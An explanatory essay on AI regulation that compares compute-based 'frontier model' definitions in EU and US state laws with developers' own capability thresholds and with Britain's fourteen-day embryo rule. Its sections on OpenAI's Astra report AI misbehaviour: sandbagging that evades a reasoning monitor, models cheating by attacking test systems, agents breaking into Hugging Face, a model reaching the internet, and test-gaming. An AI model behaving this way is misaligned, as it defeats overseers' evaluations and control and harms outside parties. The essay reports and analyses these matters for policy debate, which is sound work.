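New York's law originally identified large developers by how much they spent on computation, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final definition, as given in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, contains no separate test for distilled models.

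Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when the governor signed its law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states. Illinois added an annual independent audit for the largest developers, the first such requirement in American law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

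| Law | Name of the category | Training computation | Revenue test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | None |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year |
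| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year |

Under the EU's Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that they do above 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the American statutes the threshold is part of the definition, so a general-purpose model that used slightly less computation is not a frontier model, however dangerous it turns out to be. The European approach allows better judgements about individual models but leaves developers less certain whether the rules apply to them.

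### A worked example

A good rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a model is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

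For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is below the European threshold. Training the same model on 30 trillion tokens would double the total to 1.26 × 10^25, which is above it. The model would cross the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens. Versions trained on 23 trillion and 25 trillion tokens would probably be hard to tell apart, but European law presumes systemic risk only in the second.

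The same model would need about 238 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold. The technology is the same in both places, so technical facts alone can't explain why the thresholds differ tenfold. The laws also impose different duties, and legislators had to decide how cautious to be and how many companies to burden.

### Counting operations and counting days

Warnock wanted a number of days because nobody could dispute it. Anderljung and colleagues gave similar reasons for counting operations, saying that the count is simple and objective and that a developer can work it out in advance. They added that computation is expensive, so a developer who can pay for that much can probably afford to comply with the rules.

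Both counts are proxies, which a rule uses because they are easier to measure than what it is really about. Days are a reliable proxy for an embryo's stage of development because embryos grow at much the same speed from one decade to the next. But AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, two years after one model took 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. The second model would be as capable as the first but well outside the American definition.

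Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested a threshold that falls over time, using a formula based on how well new models perform on standard tests. None of the three states included such a formula in its definition, perhaps because a fixed number is easier to explain and plan around.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Since 2024 they have sold models that reason before they answer, and longer reasoning often gives better results on hard problems. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. The model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations for an answer of a thousand tokens, and a thousand times as many if it first produces a million tokens of reasoning. The American thresholds include the training that teaches a model to reason but not the reasoning it does in use. Two systems with the same training total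 may therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long they reason.

The count of operations becomes less reliable every year for ordinary AI models. The count of days has also begun to become unreliable, but only after almost forty years and only for embryo models, which are a new kind of entity.

A scientist who ends an experiment on day thirteen has done exactly what Parliament wanted. But a developer who ends training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations avoids the duties in all three states, even though the model may be as dangerous as one just over the threshold.

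A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. Only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations when Crowell & Moring published *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* in 2026, but the firm cites projections of about thirty by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these projections are right, most models the law calls "frontier" in 2030 will be well behind the frontier in the ordinary sense.

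### What the category leaves out

Some of the excluded systems are clearly dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper's definition of a frontier model excludes this system because it does only one kind of task. Anderljung and colleagues thought that laws against making weapons were a better way to deal with it, since anyone who builds such a tool can foresee the harm. It is reasonable to leave such systems to other laws, but it means that a system's exclusion from the category is no evidence that it is safe.

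The category also leaves out most companies that use AI. A firm that only uses, hosts or builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank whose chatbot runs on such a model and gives customers bad advice would have no duties under that law, although other laws may apply.

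The revenue test further divides frontier developers. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a model as large as any rival's and still avoid the heaviest duties. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford auditors and compliance staff, but it is very weak evidence of how dangerous the company's model is.

The state laws also limit which harms they cover, mainly through their definitions of "catastrophic risk". In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill that became law, the term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people. New York's definition, as Cooley describes it, concerns a single incident in which a model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without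 meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not pose a catastrophic risk under these definitions.

So legislators' choice of which harms to count was at least as important a value judgement as their choice of which models to call "frontier". Anyone who debates only the label or the number of operations will overlook the choice of harms.

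### Is "frontier AI" a harmful term?

Gina Helfrich, who works on AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024 that people should reject the term. She objected that "frontier" recalls colonial expansion, in which settlers treated inhabited land as empty and open to whoever arrived first. She also thought that the term draws attention away from the harms AI already causes and toward hypothetical future dangers, and that this suits the companies that promoted it.

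Her point about colonialism fairly describes the word's associations, but it is less convincing about the word's effects. People also speak of the frontiers of medicine or mathematics, and a legislator who hears "frontier model" may think only of the latest technology. The concern about attention is more serious, because the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, invasion of privacy and fraud against individuals.

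Newer critics have made related complaints about AI vocabulary in general. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that "AI" is not a single thing, and that rules should target particular systems and the harms they cause. A chatbot for children, for example, needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) objects that much of the field's language is imprecise and makes machines sound human. "Frontier model" is open to the Federation's objection because it groups systems by how much computation went into them rather than by what people use them for. The term doesn't make a machine sound human, however.

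Defenders of the category can reply that nobody proposed it as the whole of AI policy. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that their proposals would complement that work. The proposals do leave room for it, but legislatures have limited time, and a bill about catastrophes may still crowd out one about hiring software. The undated post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* similarly calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against limiting AI governance to them.

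These dangers also look less hypothetical to governments than they once did. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested that their talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This makes the dangers harder to dismiss as a distraction, though it doesn't show that they deserve more attention than discrimination.

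Another reply is that a narrow category spares small developers. Very few start-ups can afford 10^26 operations, and the revenue test exempts most of those that can from the heaviest duties. This is a good reason to keep the category small, but it concerns the cost of regulation, not the danger of the models. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same number but imposes lighter duties. His objection applied equally to both bills, so he presumably found it less important when compliance cost less.

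The California Legislature accepted the objection in the text of *California SB 53* (2025). It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. The legislature was candid about the category's limits, but this finding does not oblige anyone to act on it.

### Would a plain description do as well?

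If legislators replaced "frontier model" in the state laws with "a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations", every duty would stay the same, because that is roughly what the term means there.

The substitution makes more difference to the public argument. "We should regulate frontier models" sounds almost self-evident, since the phrase suggests that these are the models most likely to cause new kinds of trouble. "We should regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations" invites the question of why that number was chosen. Supporters then have to explain how computation relates to danger, which dangers matter and how much developers should have to pay to reduce them. The label makes these questions easier to overlook, but it doesn't settle them.

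Who can change the category also matters. The European Commission can amend the threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In the American states, the legislature must pass a new law, although from 2027 a California department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. These legal definitions are all more stable than Biden's executive order, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office, and than the danger levels that developers define for themselves.

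Easy revision is more valuable for a computation threshold than it was for the fourteen-day limit on embryo research. Parliament could leave that limit alone for decades, and its stability reassured people. A computation threshold left alone that long would eventually cover nearly every general-purpose model if developers used cheaper computation to build larger models, or few of the dangerous ones if they found ways to need less. But regulators can revise the definition in either direction. Companies can press for a higher threshold as their models grow, while Anderljung and colleagues worried that regulators would gradually extend their list of dangerous capabilities and so overburden developers.

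### A label that brings things in

Supporters of embryo research used "pre-embryo" to exclude the early embryo from the protection that many people thought embryos deserved. Legislators use "frontier model" for the opposite purpose, to bring some systems under regulation, and they have no special name for the systems left out.

Someone who accepted "pre-embryo" uncritically would therefore worry less about the thing it named, while someone who accepts "frontier model" may worry less about everything the term leaves out, such as a hiring system or a small model for designing chemicals. The second effect is harder to notice. Opponents of embryo research could point to the embryo in the dish and say that the word disguised it, but the systems outside the frontier category are many and varied, and no single critic speaks for all the people they might harm.

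### "Super Intelligence" in Washington and "AI" in Beijing

On 22 September 2026, President Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications (The Straits Times, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*). He considered the new term much more accurate because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

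Chinese President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week, and the two governments announced a new dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

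This was a mild disagreement in which each government could keep its own term without publicly contradicting the other. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name, and Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. A Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later, another spokesman still called the talks an artificial intelligence dialogue.

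Comparing the two official texts tests whether the choice of name matters. Both describe a dialogue about "risks and benefits", a next exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. They differ mainly in that one uses "SI" and the other "AI", so the name seems to have made no difference to what the two sides agreed.

It could make more difference in American politics, because "superintelligence" already had a narrower meaning there. People who study AI risk generally use it for a system far more capable than any human. Both meanings appear in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a November report by the American government's international broadcaster. VOA says SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". But it also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field",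 and a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence".

A reader who has adopted the official usage could think Ansari is proposing a ban on every chatbot. Trump, who opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, could also seem to be defending the machines Wang warns about, when he may simply mean the AI industry. The new usage fits Stevenson's account of persuasive definition fairly well, since it applies an impressive word to ordinary software. Trump may sincerely think the word is more accurate, but "super" doesn't seem to describe a spam filter.

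Negotiators on the incident channel have a more practical problem of definition, because they will have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and the terms "SI" and "AI" don't define that. In November, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides wanted a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

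## Who decides what is too dangerous when AI developers set capability thresholds?

A computation threshold determines which developers have legal duties, but legislators have mostly relied on developers' own limits to determine when a model is too dangerous to train or release. These limits are called capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which developers say they will apply stronger safeguards. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they set and assess these thresholds and to follow their published rules, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

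In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, which makes that threshold a good one to follow from beginning to end.

### Choosing the harm

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI undertook to guard against "severe harm", which it defined as a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Illinois legislators used a figure of more than fifty people in an earlier version of their law, so an attack that killed five hundred would have counted as a catastrophe there but would fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI explained that it has other safeguards for smaller harms and wanted the worst ones to get the most attention. That is reasonable, but someone still had to choose the number, because it could not be determined by experiment.

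OpenAI also decided to track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from its earlier list, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that a need for wider solutions does not relieve the company of responsibility.

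He has a point, because the conditions favour sudden harms that engineers can test for. A model that gradually made millions of people easier to manipulate might do great damage without meeting the conditions. Such a harm can drop off the list because it is hard to measure, even if nobody thinks it matters less.

### From a description to a test score

OpenAI described two levels of ability in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Zero-days are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Soon after publication, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High level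 as vague and said the Critical one "sounds extremely high". Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI announced a model at the Critical level.

No test directly measures whether a model can break into "many" systems that are "critical", so OpenAI used substitutes, which it described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspected that the model had partly relied on memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

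OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

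A strict reader could have concluded from this that Astra did not meet the first condition, since a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" critical systems. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, which was cautious and probably right, because a model that can break into two such systems in a few days may well manage others. But the same wording would have allowed a less cautious company to decide the opposite. The choice depends on a value judgment about whether it is worse to restrict a safe model by mistake or to release a dangerous one.

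The link between score and danger is even weaker in biology. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level has a model predict how small changes to a human protein will affect its function. The company scores the predictions with R², a statistic on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of fourteen outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI admitted that setting such a threshold was difficult and that the protein is not itself a threat. The experts could judge which score would be impressive, but using that score to estimate the chance that somebody designs a new pathogen requires several more assumptions.

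All such tests also depend on the model doing its best. When OpenAI instructed Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model hiding its abilities.

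### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

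OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It released the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber abilities, and planned a wider programme for defenders later.

In its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. It did not halt all work on Astra, and continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. It could reply that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, by which time the safeguards existed. That is consistent with the framework, but the promise is weak because OpenAI chose when to designate the model, so it could finish the safeguards first and never have to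 halt.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. Two weeks later, the company designated Astra under the 2025 wording.

The people who made these decisions all worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to.

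They ultimately judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has not published a number for "sufficiently", but it has published some evidence. In a test of attempts to trick the models into hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has further filters as a backup to those refusals. When OpenAI gave the models impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

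How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on who gains and who might suffer. Software companies gain a tool that can find flaws before criminals do, and customers gain a better assistant. OpenAI gains revenue and keeps up with its rivals. A hospital that cannot afford to update its computers shares the risk and may get none of these benefits. The release may still have been right, since attackers might soon have similar tools from elsewhere and defenders need a head start. But OpenAI weighed these risks and benefits on the hospital's behalf and was not required to consult it.

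OpenAI has since delayed other work without relying on a threshold. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, cited the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as a model the company was holding back. OpenAI also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

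### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *CB Threat Models*, a set of published notes on the policy, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, while CB-2 covers new ones.

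In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to its Transparency Hub, it later gave the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Treating a model "as having" an ability is a precaution that doesn't require the company to prove the model has it. OpenAI similarly acted on Astra before it was sure.

CB-2 is more contentious, partly because its wording has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier description concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new description, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientists might have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

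In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. That finding fits the new wording of the threshold better than the old. The change may have been an honest attempt to say what Anthropic had meant all along, but an outsider can't tell, because the same company wrote the threshold, reworded it and judged the model against it.

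Outsiders can at least examine the published evidence. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that the later Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, and noted that the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause is most needed when companies are competing, so it is worth much less if it lapses under competition, although a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival takes the lead. According to *Section 2*, from the same set of notes, the new policy also puts less weight on whether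 a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

Anthropic can still choose to slow down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, it recently delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

### Are thresholds worth having?

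The best argument for capability thresholds is that people write them before they know which product will be affected. Executives with a finished model and impatient customers are badly placed to decide how much danger is too much. If they have already published a threshold, they must either respect it or explain in public why they haven't. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August would have meant little if the company had not defined "Critical" the year before. OpenAI also lost time and money through its delays, although the attack on Hugging Face might have led to most of them anyway.

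Thresholds also replace general assurances that are impossible to refute, such as "we take safety seriously", with claims that critics can investigate, such as "this model cannot do the work of a leading weapons scientist". Because thresholds apply only to stronger models, developers can avoid taking unnecessary precautions with weaker ones.

The model that attacked Hugging Face had not been designated Critical, as Astra was the first model to be. A model can therefore do real damage to outsiders during a test, before any decision about release, and while its developer still considers it below the most dangerous level. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the threshold did not fail by that definition. But people who had heard only that no model had reached the Critical level might have felt safer than they were.

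Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI retired two earlier cyber tests because models had become too good at them. It dropped a biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out from a stray label how many answers were correct. Developers then have to rely more on opinion as the models become more dangerous. After reading the documents for Claude Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

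Finally, developers can change the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI discloses this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Parliament has not changed the fourteen-day limit on embryo research since 1990, while OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and was rewriting it by August 2026. Some revision is unavoidable because the technology changes quickly. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its reasons within thirty days of a material change to its framework, so Californians can at least find out about the change.

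### Starting from an acceptable risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers set explicit risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much, a judgement that capability thresholds leave implicit. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model may not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Developers would choose the risk threshold first, use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base everyday decisions on the resulting capability thresholds.

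A calculation with invented figures shows how this would work. Suppose that 200 criminal groups would like to cause a disastrous cyberattack, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The expected number of disasters is then

200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years.

If a new model tripled each group's chance, the figure would rise by 0.04 to 0.06. Suppose also that the largest increase anyone will accept is 0.01. An ability that triples the chance would then exceed the threshold, and the developer could release the model only with safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of the added risk. Defining "sufficiently" with numbers like these lets others dispute the definition.

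This method is weak because nobody knows the true figures. If each group's chance were really one in 1,000, the same model would add 0.4 disasters a year, and the safeguards would have to remove 97.5 per cent of that. A small-looking error in the first estimate therefore changes the decision. Koessler and her colleagues accepted that risk estimates are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly, so they kept capability thresholds for that purpose.

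Their method still requires a value judgement, since someone must choose the figure of 0.01. But it separates how likely the harm is, which is a question for experts, from how much of it other people should have to accept, on which experts have no special authority. The authors thought companies should start setting risk thresholds, but that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to do so.

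### Who has the power to say no?

The difference from embryo research is clearest in who took each decision.

| | Embryo research in Britain after 1990 | Dangerous abilities in AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the limit | A public inquiry with a philosopher in the chair | The developer's own staff |
| Who adopted it | MPs and peers, in free votes | The developer's leaders |
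| Who applies it | A public licensing authority | The developer, with some outside assessors |
| Who can change it | Parliament | The developer, which must explain material changes under some state laws |
| What a breach can lead to | Loss of a licence, or prison | Civil penalties in some states, lawsuits and bad publicity |

New arrangements are starting to fill the gaps in the right-hand column. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers. In September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside review. OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

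Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. She added that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

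The terms on which Apollo may publish its findings are better than one might expect. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

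OpenAI's arrangement with its assessors resembles the Voluntary Licensing Authority of 1985 more than the statutory regulator that replaced it. In both cases, the people who wanted to do the work invited others to watch them before any law required it. But the Authority approved each embryo research project before it began, while OpenAI's assessors study and report, and the published terms don't let them stop a training run or a release. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of eighty incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can decide whether the company broke the law, but only after the damage has occurred.

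OpenAI's leaders have since said that they should not make the largest of these decisions. Around the end of November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve. InfoCom reports that the two believe society must decide where the limits should be. They left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play.

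They also suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI called this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity, like a count of operations, is only distantly related to any particular harm, so society would need much more information than a number to decide what is too dangerous.

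### Would a Warnock Committee work for AI?

Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at the AI company DeepMind, offers a model for such a decision in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). She argues that societies have shaped powerful technologies before, and the Warnock Committee is one of her main examples. It put people from outside science in charge of a moral question, listened to the public and found a compromise with a clear limit. She argues that the limit helped science by reassuring the public and giving British researchers confidence that the law would protect them. She wants people who are not technologists to have a similar part in deciding what AI is for and what limits it must have.

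The Warnock committee, which recommended the fourteen-day limit, could admit in print that it was choosing a line, partly to calm public anxiety. Its report named all sixteen members and included the objections of those who disagreed. An AI company rarely publishes dissent from its own safety group and, unlike the committee, has a product to sell.

The Commons still backed a ban seven months after the inquiry. The settlement that Harding admires also needed voluntary supervision, a long campaign, free votes, and a regulator that could refuse a licence. Without these, companies could praise an AI inquiry's report but ignore it.

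People disagreed about embryo research mainly because they disagreed about the embryo's moral status. The dispute over Astra is different, because nobody doubts that hospital patients should be protected. People disagree about how likely Astra is to contribute to an attack on them, and how much of that risk is worth accepting for better defences and other benefits. An inquiry can help decide how much risk to accept. To judge how likely Astra is to contribute to an attack, a committee of thoughtful laypeople would depend on evidence that comes mostly from the developers.

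McLaren could also tell the committee in 1982 what an embryo would look like on the fifteenth day, and her account is still broadly correct. Nobody could have told a similar committee in, say, April 2025 which abilities a model would have by September 2026. Any numerical threshold the committee set then might have been useless by the time it published it. Unlike an embryo kept in a laboratory, a model can also harm people in countries that had no say in its release.

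A sensible version of Harding's proposal would therefore ask an inquiry to decide which harms matter most, how much added risk the public should bear and what benefits would justify it, rather than to set a new fourteen-day limit. Koessler and her colleagues wanted companies to make these decisions openly and regulators to make them eventually. Technical staff at a public body could turn the decisions into tests and replace the tests when they stop being useful. That body would need its own access to the models and the power to delay a release. The Warnock Committee took almost two years to report and Parliament took six more to legislate, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first suspecting that it was Critical.
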